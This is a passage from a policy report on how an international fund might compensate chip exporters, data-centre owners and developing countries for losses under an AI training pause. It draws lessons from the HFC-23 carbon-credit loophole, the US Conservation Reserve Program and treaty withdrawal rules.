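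The busiest site would therefore demand the most to close, while the one that the training ban had ruined would accept almost nothing. This would help a fund retire chips cheaply, but it would hardly compensate an owner who had lost $26 billion. The busiest site's bid comes to $6.5 million per megawatt, compared with an average of €66,259 in Germany's first coal auction. The fund could rank bids by price per H100-equivalent, much as Germany took carbon emissions into account.

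A later pause would reduce these claims. If inference earned $7 billion a year, starting the pause a year later than in the example would cut the lost profit from $7.8 billion to $5.4 billion, and starting it with only one year of chip life left would cut it to $2.8 billion. Germany's approval process would be far too slow for AI. Chips bought when the coal law passed would have worn out before LEAG's payment was approved. A fund would have to agree its formula before the pause, pay a first instalment within months and correct the amount later.

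### Valuing a chip plant

Chip plants are more like lignite plants than hard-coal plants because a few companies own most of the capacity. The Commission accepted that Germany could not hold a proper auction for lignite when two companies owned 90% of the capacity. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. If the fund invited bids to close such plants, TSMC could ask for the maximum price and expect to get it, so the fund would have to negotiate instead.

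The hypothetical chip plant from the discussion of eligible losses lost $4 billion in value and $2.5 billion a year in profit, even after a $2 billion conversion to phone processors. Discounted at the rate used for the data centre, the lost profit is $6.5 billion over three years, or $10.1 billion over five.

The number of years of lost profit counted matters more for a chip plant than for a data centre because the plant wears out more slowly. The Commission was willing to count about three years of RWE's profits because traders in Germany sell electricity roughly that far ahead. A chip maker could ask for a longer period if its customers had signed longer contracts, but beyond those contracts its forecasts would be as speculative as Germany's first estimates for lignite. Book value, by contrast, can understate the loss. Once an owner has written off a plant's cost, it would receive nothing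 on this measure, however much the plant still earns. RWE had already written off most of its units.

LEAG's arrangement would work better than a single lump sum. The fund could pay the $2 billion conversion cost at the start, then pay for lost profits calculated each year, up to an agreed maximum. A fair chip price for that calculation would be hard to find. Electricity still has a market price after a lignite plant closes, and Germany could correct for the closure's effect on that price because it was only a few per cent. A pause might cut demand for AI chips by 20% or more, and a production cap might push their price up. Either way, the price after the pause would be a poor guide to what the plant would have earned without it. Prices in contracts signed before the negotiations began would be better evidence, and a company could not change them to increase its claim.

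Compensating the owner leaves out the workers, suppliers and local governments that depend on the plant. Germany planned to spend €40 billion on the coal exit. According to Balkan Green Energy News, that total included investment in coal regions, payments to workers and compensation for owners. The €4.35 billion for RWE and LEAG is about 11% of it. South Korea or Taiwan might face similar demands from towns built around chip plants, though converted plants would keep many of their workers. If the fund paid for regional aid as well as lost profits, it would have to avoid counting wages twice, because a region's losses include the pay of workers whose redundancy costs the company may already have claimed.

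## Keeping payments from rewarding new chips

A fund that pays owners to leave chips idle could give them a reason to buy more. Germany ran little risk of this when it paid for coal plants to close, since nobody was likely to build a lignite plant just to be paid for closing it. Buying chips is easier than building a power plant, and chips that will never run need little more than a warehouse. There is a precedent in carbon trading, where factories appear to have made extra greenhouse gas so that they could be paid for destroying it.

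### When the waste is worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a small amount of HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Industrialised countries bought the credits and counted them towards their emissions targets.

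The rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The equipment needed to deal with it cost only about a couple of million dollars per factory, according to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007). For each kilogram of refrigerant, at €10 a credit and a typical waste rate of 3%, the sums were:

| Item | Per kilogram of HCFC-22 |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 0.03 kg |
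| Credits for destroying it | 0.351 |
| Income from the credits | €3.51 |
| Cost of destroying it | €0.09 |
| Price of the refrigerant | about €1.60 |

A factory could earn more than twice as much from its waste as from the refrigerant it produced. It could have given the refrigerant away and still made a profit, as long as the refrigerant cost less than €3.42 a kilogram to make.

Nineteen plants joined, and they made almost all the HFC-22 produced in developing countries. Producers in those countries had previously released all their HFC-23, so the credits did cut emissions. But destroying the gas would have cost about $31 million a year, while the plants expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth €820 million at €10 each. Michael Wara, who had studied the market, told Marketplace that this was probably not the best use of the money.

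### What the safeguards missed

The CDM's board saw the danger early and admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. It also capped the creditable waste rate at 3%. The American manufacturer DuPont had reduced its own rate to 1.3% and wanted the board to use that figure, but the projects' backers replied that plants in developing countries couldn't match it. The board had data from only two plants when it chose 3%. The 19 plants that eventually took part reported an average rate of 2.99%.

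Participating plants also increased their output by 50% between 2002 and 2004, while analysts had predicted 33% growth for the industry. None of this proves manipulation, because demand for refrigerants was rising and a plant might waste 3% for ordinary technical reasons.

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found stronger evidence by comparing periods when plants could and could not claim credits for destroying HFC-23. The plants produced significantly less of the gas in the periods without credits. The CDM's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made, which suggests that they would not have produced some of the HFC-23 they destroyed if there had been no credits.

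The overall harm to the climate may still have been small. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, estimated that the reductions for which plants received too few credits nearly equalled those for which they received too many. A plant can receive too few if, for example, it destroys gas above its limit. But the incentive that Schneider identified remained, and buyers still paid far more than the work cost.

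Russian plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, a related scheme with even weaker oversight. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes how Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the plants' waste before and after crediting began in 2008. At one plant, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%. Growing sales cannot explain the increase because useful output did not rise to match. Schneider estimated that Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million extra credits.

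Governments had little reason to require factories to destroy HFC-23, because such a law could have ended the factories' claim to credits. China instead taxed the credit income at 65%. Some buyers also had a stake in the scheme. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, complained that the World Bank had published its view of the controversy without disclosing that it was involved in buying almost 129 million HFC-23 credits, worth €775 million.

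The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 after its experts confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), which had requested the review when it was called CDM Watch. The European Union barred companies from using HFC-23 credits in its carbon market starting in May 2013.

Ending the payments led producers to threaten to release huge amounts of HFC-23, Nichols reported in *World facing "climate bomb" of super-greenhouse gases*. A scientist at the Environmental Investigation Agency, quoted in an opinion piece on Truthout, called this "extortion". The threat was somewhat credible, because a factory that destroys gas only for the income has no reason to continue once the income stops. Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* (2014) warned that low demand for credits was putting such gas-destruction projects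 at risk.

It is still unclear how much HFC-23 escapes from factories. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels reported on these emissions in 2025, and that November the parties asked them to further analyze the gap between reported emissions and those calculated from atmospheric measurements, according to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). The parties also invited countries to explain voluntarily how they estimate their emissions, if they had not already done so. An AI fund would have no air samples to check claims against, so it could pay safely only if hidden chips could be detected.

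### The break-even payment for an idle chip

A fund might compensate owners who have to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't establish. If anyone could claim, buying a chip just to leave it idle would be profitable whenever the yearly payment exceeded:

purchase price × cost of capital + fall in the chip's value + storage and inspection

The following figures are illustrative. A chip costs $30,000, close to the price of an H100 in 2025. Capital costs 7.5% a year, or $2,250, and storage and inspection cost $600. Suppose the fund's payments replace the income of the hypothetical data centre valued earlier, which had $26 billion of chips and networking and earned $10 billion a year. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 867,000 chips, each earning about $11,500 a year.

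| Fall in the chip's value in one year | Break-even payment | Owner's profit at $11,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,850 | $8,650 |
| 20% | $8,850 | $2,650 |
| 40% | $14,850 | −$3,350 |

In the middle case, an investor who bought a million chips for $30 billion would make $2.65 billion in the first year, on top of the 7.5% return. The investor would need no electricity, cooling or customers. Companies that run chips have to wait for power connections and buildings, so the stock of idle chips could grow faster than the stock in use. The purchases would also count as sales for the chip makers, which would reduce the losses they could claim from the fund.

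The pause could make hoarding more profitable. If it restricted research into better chips and capped production, old chips would hold their value and the break-even payment would fall towards $2,850. A payment that seemed too low to encourage hoarding before the agreement could then encourage it afterwards.

Still, the temptation is weaker than it was with HFC-23. Those credits were worth almost forty times the cost of destroying the gas, while a payment of $11,500 is only 1.3 times the break-even amount in the middle case. A moderately lower payment would make hoarding unprofitable.

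A high payment could also reduce the legal use of AI. An owner who could earn $8,000 a year by renting out a chip for inference would prefer $11,500 for switching it off. The fund would then pay to remove computing that the treaty allows and customers want. To avoid this, the fund should pay only for chips that inspectors have ordered an owner to switch off, and only if the owner has cooperated with them. Without the second condition, an owner could make a chip's use hard to verify to get paid.

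### Other ways to manufacture a claim

If an agreement protected only chips installed before a cutoff date, buyers expecting the cutoff would hurry to install more. The pause would then begin with more hardware to monitor, and the fund would owe money on chips that owners might not otherwise have bought.

Claims based on forecasts are easy to inflate. In the earlier example of a chip plant, counting planned growth raised the claim from $12.5 billion to $32.5 billion. A company could publish an expansion plan it never intended to finance, and its government would gain by endorsing it. The fund could require proof of signed contracts and money already spent, although this would exclude some honest plans at an early stage.

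A government might also postpone its own limits on AI, as the governments of HFC-23 producers had reason to postpone limits on that gas. A country that already bans large training runs loses less from the pause, so it has a smaller claim. When calculating losses, the fund could ignore any national limits adopted after an agreed date. Contributors would then pay for some restraint that a country would have shown anyway, but they would not reward governments for delaying limits.

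Work can also move to states outside the agreement, which economists call leakage. Suppose the fund pays $11,500 each for 100,000 chips that go idle in a member state, and their owner then rents 60,000 chips in a non-member state for the same work. The fund has spent $1.15 billion to take only 40,000 chips out of use, or $28,750 each, nearly the price of a new chip. Denying new chips to non-members would not prevent this, because they could still rent out the chips they already had. The fund could make payment depend on what a company and its affiliates do worldwide, but the company's researchers could still leave to work for a foreign rival with no claim on the fund.

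A state could threaten to start a frontier AI programme so that the fund would pay it to drop the plan. The fund could ignore a mere announcement, since making one takes little effort, but chips on order would make the threat harder to dismiss.

### Whether a refusal to pay is believable

A fund could respond to such threats by announcing that it will never pay for new programmes, but people might not believe it. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) explains why, using a model of a factory that is worth building only if its owner can sell credits for cleaning up its emissions. The CDM's board would prefer that the owner not build the factory, but once it exists, the board must either issue the credits or let the factory pollute freely. Issuing the credits does less harm, so the board issues them, and the owner builds because he expects this. The board in the model already knows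 exactly what would have happened without the credits, so better baseline data alone would not help.

In an AI version with invented numbers, a state could spend $10 billion on a training site outside the agreement. The site would earn nothing, but the state would accept $12 billion to close it. If the members think leaving it open would do $50 billion of damage, they will want to pay once it exists, whatever they said earlier. The state builds the site because it expects them to pay.

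Calel argues that dealing with a series of such owners would not help the board, because each does best by building and waiting for the credits. That seems too pessimistic, since an investor would look at how the previous one had fared. The CDM did keep new HCFC-22 plants out, even when China argued for including them, but this left those plants with no financial incentive to destroy their waste gas.

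A pause agreement can forbid AI programmes that states might otherwise be paid to stop. If a member trains a prohibited model, it breaks the treaty, and the other members can respond with inspections and penalties instead of money. They have fewer options against a non-member, so refusing to pay non-members would be believable only if the coalition could stop their programmes in some other way.

### What each remedy gives up

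The best single protection is to pay nothing for chips acquired after a cut-off date that falls before negotiations begin, provided that the pause also binds the owners who go unpaid. The date must already have passed when governments announce it. The Clean Development Mechanism did not meet this condition, because governments agreed the mechanism in 1997 but its baseline years ran from 2000 to 2004. Even a secret date could leak, so a fund might choose a date well before the first official contacts.

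An early cut-off date leaves out most owners. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps tripling each year, as it roughly did in 2025, a cut-off one year before the pause would cover about a third of the chips, and one two years before would cover about a ninth. Owners of the rest would lose income without compensation, and many would oppose the agreement. Governments could defend the exclusion if they had given a public warning by the cut-off date, but in 2026 none had announced talks on a pause.

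Past baselines limit how much each owner can claim. They work best when the fund uses records that already existed, such as audited accounts and customs data. However, they leave out growth, which could leave an exporter such as South Korea with no claim. They also penalise early restraint, because a company that had already slowed its training would have a lower baseline than a competitor that had not.

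A common benchmark avoids part of that problem. Schneider proposed crediting HFC-23 against an ambitious standard instead of each plant's own record, and the CDM later capped claims at 1% of refrigerant output. At €10 a credit, that cap would have reduced the income from €3.51 to €1.17 per kilogram of refrigerant. A plant would no longer gain by generating more HFC-23 per kilogram, but €1.17 was still thirteen times the cost of destruction, so the plant could gain by making more refrigerant, up to its production limit. An AI fund could likewise pay every owner what an efficient data centre would lose. Inefficient owners would receive less than they had lost, and some of their governments might refuse to join.

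Payment at cost deals with this excess profit directly. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* describes proposals from 2010 to stop overpaying for HFC-23 destruction. Calel suggests that, if the CDM's board cannot commit to withholding credits, a multilateral fund should pay for such reductions directly. For an idle chip, a strict version would reimburse only the $600 for storage and inspection, so nobody would buy chips to collect the payment. But the owner of an existing chip would still bear the other $8,250 of the break-even cost. Payment at cost therefore works better for equipment and monitoring than for a chip exporter's lost profit.

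Declining rates reduce the reward for holding chips over time, but they are easy to design badly. Suppose the payment starts at $11,500 and halves each year. In the middle case, an investor could buy a chip, collect the first payment, and sell the chip before the rate fell, for a profit of $2,650. If the fund instead required owners to keep each registered chip idle for five years, by which time it would be worthless, the investor would lose almost $13,000 in present value on the same payments. However, under this schedule an honest owner's compensation would fall faster than its losses. Governments would also have less reason to stay in the agreement each year, so they would demand more at renewal.

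If the fund bought chips and destroyed them, the yearly payments would end and the owner would have nothing to switch back on. The price would have to be too low to reward new production. An investor who paid $30,000 for a chip would lose money by selling it to the fund for $24,000, but Nvidia, at its current margin, could make the same chip for roughly $7,500 and sell it to the fund at a large profit. The fund would need to accept only chips sold before the cut-off date, and to check their serial numbers against sales records.

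Destruction would also remove chips that could have done useful inference, and it couldn't be undone if governments later decided that the pause had been a mistake. Buying the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025 would cost about $146 billion at $24,000 each, 50% more than the estimated first-year losses outside the United States.

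## Setting payments when the pause has no end date

Turning the estimate of $95 billion in first-year losses outside the United States into a total budget requires knowing how long the pause will last. Even a single buyout has to be based on an assumed number of years. Most plans for a long pause would end it when certain conditions are met, and nobody can say when that will be.

### How long a pause might last

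In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. Other writers think governments should never allow AI to reach certain levels of capability, so the treaty they propose would be permanent.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the terms for ending nine treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of the clauses he found cover states that want to leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms had a 15-year term with a five-year extension, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

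For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation. The organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the limit on training, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. Finke does not favour a fixed term alone, because reaching an expiry date is little evidence that AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race.

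A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because a frontier data centre has taken about that long to build, and he wanted members to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that had enough chips and had started building. About 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites have longer notice periods. Contributors able to budget for five years could therefore be sure of only four months' restraint.

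### What a long pause would cost

A discount rate is the yearly percentage used to convert future money into its value today. At 5%, $105 due in a year is worth $100 now. If losses start at L and grow at a rate g each year, the present value of T years of losses is:

L × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T] / (r − g)

Here r is the discount rate, and the fund pays at the end of each year. The table applies the formula to the $95 billion estimate, with an assumed discount rate of 5%. All amounts are illustrative, in billions of dollars.

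| Length of pause | Losses stay constant | Losses grow 3% a year | Losses grow 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 177 | 179 | 181 |
| 5 years | 411 | 435 | 452 |
| 10 years | 734 | 831 | 905 |
| 20 years | 1,184 | 1,517 | 1,810 |
| No end | 1,900 | 4,750 | No limit |

In the last column, losses grow at the discount rate, and the formula would divide by zero. Each year adds another $90 billion in today's money, so the total never stops rising.

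Growth of 5% a year in the lost AI income barely changes the two-year bill, but it raises the twenty-year bill by more than half. Growth could also be much faster. At 20% a year, which is slow by the standards of 2026, the twenty-year bill would be $8.5 trillion. The discount rate has a smaller effect over that period. Using 7.5%, the rate applied earlier to companies, would reduce the twenty-year bill for constant losses from $1,184 billion to $968 billion.

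Governments could agree on all these rates and still disagree about the total. Suppose losses are constant and contributors think the pause has a 25% chance of ending each year, so that it lasts four years on average. They would value the whole claim at $317 billion. Recipients who put the chance at 5%, for an average of twenty years, would value it at $950 billion. Neither side could prove the other wrong, because the length of the pause depends on future safety research and politics.

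### Losses that fade and losses that compound

An owner can lose income from a chip only for as long as the chip would have lasted. The hypothetical data centre valued earlier, whose chips had three years of life left, would lose $7.8 billion in profit whether the pause lasted three years or thirty.

Chip plants last longer, but their owners' losses should also fade. Once a plant was due for replacement, its owner could put the replacement money into another business and would lose only the difference between that business's returns and the plant's. If the $95 billion shrank by a fifth each year, losses would total $355 billion over ten years and $380 billion over an endless pause, so continuing the pause past the first decade would add at most $25 billion.

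The loss from forgone growth compounds instead. In the central example, slower growth cost a group of developing countries $30 billion in the first year. If growth slowed by the same amount the next year, their income would be $60 billion lower than without the pause. By the fourth year the gap would be $120 billion, more than the exporters and investors lost in the first year. The present value of the losses would be about $1.2 trillion over ten years and about $3.3 trillion over twenty, before allowing for the countries' other growth. Part of the gap could remain after the pause until new models helped them catch up.

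These losses depend on how much progress the pause stops. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a limit on training compute. The draft treaty also restricts research, so it would prevent much of that improvement and make the losses larger.

A fund should therefore not use one growth rate for everyone. Payments to exporters and investors could decline on a schedule set at the start. A fixed entitlement for developing countries would be enough for a short pause, but in a longer one it would fall further behind their losses each year, so the amount would need to rise at each renewal.

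### Buying restraint or renting it

A fund could pay a state to pause with a single lump sum, with annual payments, or with renewable fixed-term contracts. The table compares these options for a state that loses $10 billion a year. The lump sum assumes a ten-year pause. The fixed-term contracts last five years, are paid in advance, and renew at the same price. Amounts are present values in billions of dollars.

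| Pause lasts | State's loss | Lump sum | Annual rent | Five-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19 | 77 | 19 | 43 |
| 10 years | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| 20 years | 125 | 77 | 125 | 125 |

The lump sum would overpay the state by almost $60 billion if the pause ended early and leave it nearly $50 billion short if the pause lasted twenty years. Once paid, the state would also have no financial reason to keep complying. Rent follows the loss closely, but contributors would have to commit to payments with no known end date. A fixed term limits that commitment. On Finke's timetable, covering five years of constant losses would cost $411 billion, and a two-year extension would add $138 billion.

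Harstad (2011), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, modelled a foreign buyer who can either buy or rent a forest to stop its owner from logging it. If the owner expects an offer soon, she leaves the trees alone, and as long as she does, the buyer has no reason to pay. The owner therefore sometimes logs the forest, even though the buyer values conserving it more than she values logging it. Renting creates the same problem in every period, so in the model the forest almost certainly disappears eventually.

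Renting can still be better when the buyer would struggle to protect what it bought. In the published version of the model, Harstad (2016) finds that renting is better only if both the owner's gain from logging and the buyer's cost of protection are large. Both conditions seem to hold for AI. A chip exporter could earn a great deal by resuming sales, and a fund that bought a Korean chip plant could not stop the Korean government from taking it back.

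The model's pessimistic result depends partly on the assumption that the owner sets the price. A single buyer with some bargaining power would buy immediately at the lowest price, provided that contacting the owner cost nothing. But when there are several buyers, adding more increases logging, even though the forest is worth more to them together. Contributors to an AI fund would therefore do better to negotiate as one buyer than to make separate offers to the same exporter.

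### What happened when American farm contracts expired

The US Conservation Reserve Program pays landowners to take environmentally sensitive cropland out of production for 10 to 15 years. In May 2026 it covered 26.2 million acres and cost $1.84 billion a year in rent, an average of $70.20 an acre, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Conservation Reserve Program Monthly Summary* (2026).

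Much of the land goes back to farming when the rent stops. Bigelow and Hellerstein (2020), in *In Recent Years, Most Expiring Land in the Conservation Reserve Program Returned*, followed 7.6 million acres whose contracts expired between 2013 and 2016. Owners re-enrolled 36% of it. Of the 4.9 million acres that left, 79% went into some kind of crop production, so about half of all the expiring land was growing crops again by 2017. Some owners might have wanted to stay but had fewer chances to renew, because the limit on the programme's size had fallen.

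Land planted with trees was the exception. Only 13% of the tree land that left the programme went to annual crops, and 77% remained under trees, which are expensive to clear. A chip plant rebuilt to make phone processors is more like woodland, while idle chips in a warehouse are more like grassland, because their owner can quickly switch them back on. If contributors want restraint to continue after the payments end, they should spend more on conversion and less on keeping equipment idle.

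Some landowners choose not to renew their contracts even when they can. Contracts on nearly 1.5 million acres were due to expire in September 2026, and owners offered about two-thirds of that land for re-enrolment, according to USDA (2026). A farm programme can replace the land it loses, as this one did by accepting new offers, but a pause might not survive if even one large chip exporter left.

Renewal can also mean paying for restraint that would have happened anyway. Rosenberg, Pratt and colleagues (2024), in *Land Use of Rejected, Enrolled, and Expiring Fields in the Conservation Reserve*, studied land that the programme turned down in 2016, when it rejected an unusually large share of offers. After rejection, new applicants were much more likely to grow crops than owners whose contracts had just expired, many of whom kept their land in grass or forage. A dollar spent on new applicants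 would have taken more cropland out of use than a dollar spent on renewals. After a long pause, a state that had lost its AI researchers might be slow to resume training without payment, so contributors could reasonably offer it less.

### Bargaining at each renewal

When a term ends, the side that would lose less if the talks failed can demand a better deal. An exporter that has kept its AI chip lines ready could threaten to leave and restart them, but one that has converted its plants has less leverage, so contributors could cut its payment. Economists call it a hold-up problem when a party makes a useful investment and gets a worse deal afterwards as a result.

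The hypothetical chip plant from earlier shows how this could discourage conversion. The plant loses $4 billion a year in AI profit but could earn $1.5 billion a year from phone processors after a $2 billion conversion. If the fund measures the loss again at each renewal, it will pay $4 billion a year to an unconverted plant and $2.5 billion to a converted one. The owner receives $4 billion a year either way and saves $2 billion by not converting. If the fund instead fixes the payment at $2.5 billion a year from the start, whatever the owner does, converting earns the owner an extra $1.5 billion a year.

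Research on climate treaties suggests that long contracts can help when a pause has no end date. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that countries face a hold-up problem at every negotiation if the treaty can't specify their investments. In their model, only large coalitions commit to long agreements that avoid the problem, which gives countries a reason to join. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) showed that this reason disappears if countries have a cheap clean technology they can install quickly, because hold-up then hardly matters. For AI, long contracts would probably help most with chip plants, which are expensive to convert, and least with data centres that can switch to inference.

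A long contract at a fixed price could also give recipients a stake in prolonging the pause. Suppose a state receives $10 billion a year, and its loss starts at that level but shrinks by a fifth each year. In the fifth year it loses about $4 billion, so it gains about $6 billion from the pause. Under Finke's plan, it would have to agree to the conditions for relaxing the limit that same year. A developing country on a fixed payment might have the opposite incentive because its losses would have grown, and both governments would present their positions as judgements about safety.

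Finke warns that some parties might spend money to keep an agreement in force after AI had become safe, and that developers would work to meet the letter of the conditions for relaxing it, regardless of what those conditions were meant to achieve. He considers making the absence of AI incidents one of the conditions, but notes that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents deliberately. Payments that decline over time would weaken the motive to prolong the pause but would not remove it.

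One remedy would be to leave recipients out of the decision. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity seemed too unlikely. That group could exclude states with a large financial interest. But this would exclude several of the chip exporters whose cooperation the pause needs, and the United States and China would have financial interests of their own.

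### What a state owes if it leaves

If the government terminates a Conservation Reserve Program contract for a violation, the owner must refund all past rent for the land with interest and pay damages set in the contract, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 7. Agriculture § 7.1410.52 Violations*. But the government can also decide it no longer wants the restraint. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened food supplies, it waived refunds and penalties for owners who left in the last year of their contracts, according to USDA's *Voluntary Termination of CRP Contracts Expiring on September 30, 2022* (2022).

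A full refund would be too harsh for a state that withdrew lawfully. If it had received $10 billion at the end of each of five years, it would owe $55 billion with interest at 5%. Yet it would have complied for those five years and lost the income that the payments were meant to replace. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to join. It would be fairer if the state kept what it had earned and returned only money paid in advance. If it had taken a $77 billion lump sum for ten years and left after four, it would owe $51 billion for the remaining six. A state that secretly trained a prohibited model while taking the money could still have to repay everything.

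The agreement would have to name someone to decide which rule applied. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. If a similar dispute arose over a pause, tens of billions of dollars could depend on whether the "extraordinary events" a state cited for withdrawing were genuine.

Collecting refunds would be harder still. The US government can sue a farmer, but a fund would have little power over a state that had resumed training. Paying at the end of each year would avoid most refunds after lawful withdrawals, and a deposit could cover part of the refund for a violation. Neither would deter a state that expected to dominate AI. Nvidia's AI chips alone generate about $320 billion a year in value added, and at that rate a state could earn back a $55 billion refund in about two months.

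Contributors can also leave or stop paying. Even the Conservation Reserve Program signs contracts for 10 to 15 years under much shorter authority from Congress. One recent extension continued that authority only to 30 September 2026, according to USDA. If the United States withdrew from a pause after two years, an exporter that had converted its plants in return for five annual payments of $10 billion would still be owed $27 billion in present value. It might recover some of that by selling AI chips again, but only after paying to convert the plants back. Contributors that leave before the term ends should therefore owe at least the cost of converting the plants back.

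## Choosing between cash and benefits in kind

Contributors could offer benefits other than money. A coalition that included the United States and China would control most of the leading AI models, much of the chip supply and two of the world's largest markets. Most of what the coalition could offer would be a poor substitute for cash to a chip exporter, but some could be worth more to a developing country than it cost to provide.

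### Why recipients want money and givers prefer goods

A government can spend cash on computing time, vaccines or a road. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that recipients may value cash more than goods of the same price because of this flexibility.

Suppose a coalition gives a poor country computing time with a market price of $100 million. The country would have bought $20 million of it anyway. It values the other $80 million at 30 cents on the dollar, because it needs other things more, so the gift is worth $44 million to it. If the pause has left the chips idle, the coalition pays only for electricity and upkeep, perhaps $15 million, and the gift makes sense. If customers are queuing for computing time, as they were in 2026, the coalition loses $100 million in rent and would do better to sell the time and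 send the country part of the money.

Donors often give goods rather than cash to control how recipients use the help, but between states this works only if the recipient would not have bought the goods itself. A government that had budgeted for a data centre and receives one free can spend the money on something else, including its army.

Goods can also win votes in the giving country, because its own companies supply them. Dennis and colleagues suggest expanding export finance for this reason. The US export credit bank authorised only about $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. But recipients get less for the money, since tying aid to the giver's suppliers raises costs by 15% to 30%, as estimated by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

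Cash has no advantage where the recipient cannot buy what it wants. Under the draft treaty, for example, a state outside the agreement could not count on buying AI chips from members at any price.

| Offer | Cost to the giver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to existing models | Low | Many are already free to download |
| Computing time | Low if chips are idle, otherwise lost rent | The host can cut it off |
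| Help building data centres | High | They need power, networks and skilled staff |
| Technology transfer | Low in money | Some knowledge would help a state break the pause |
| Market access | More competition for domestic firms | A later government can withdraw it |
| Security guarantee | Small unless someone tests it | Several chip exporters already have one |
| Share of future AI profits | Nothing until the profits arrive | A longer pause delays payment |

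### Offering AI itself

Dennis and colleagues divide AI benefit sharing into three types: sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the revenue from AI. They warn that some sharing may be redundant because AI already spreads through ordinary markets. The warning applies strongly to a pause that leaves existing models in use, since promising access to them would often add little.

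The cost of using the models is a bigger obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of income per person in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through a paid connection cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Dennis and colleagues note that prices per unit of text were falling quickly, so subsidies that a fund promised for ten years might no longer be needed after three.

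About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Countries where few people are online might benefit more from cables and electricity than from a better AI model. A donated data centre would also need staff, who are hard to keep. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly still worked there.

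Other proposals make access to markets or AI hardware conditional on good behaviour. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny them AI hardware. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager's group suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same as the draft treaty's main limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with a certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips.

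Both plans penalise states for staying out instead of compensating them for joining. Belfield's inducement would also be worth less under a pause. He wants states to join to get chips for frontier training and large-scale inference, and a pause would forbid frontier training.

### The United Nations' fund for AI capacity

UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI to help countries with almost no AI capacity. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, this money would help a first group of countries acquire basic skills, computing, data and models, and develop a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

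Governments and charities would provide most of the money voluntarily. Guterres also suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion of those transactions. A separate channel would handle contributions in kind, such as technical advice and working AI tools. The fund could release money as countries met agreed targets, and it would close once it met its goals.

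Progress since then has been mostly procedural. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks its digital commitments, marks the milestone as completed because Guterres submitted the report. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he was still calling for the fund, now with a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). He has also promised further recommendations, and more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a related training network (Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). Nominating an existing centre is an easy contribution for a government to make.

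Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But in the same week the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Even at $3 billion, the fund would cover only a tenth of the $30 billion given earlier as a central illustration of what developing countries might forgo in the first year of a pause. It is also meant to spread AI whether or not there is a pause. A pause coalition could still use the fund's technical panels and its channel for in-kind help, which would be quicker than building new ones.

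### What the nuclear bargain bought

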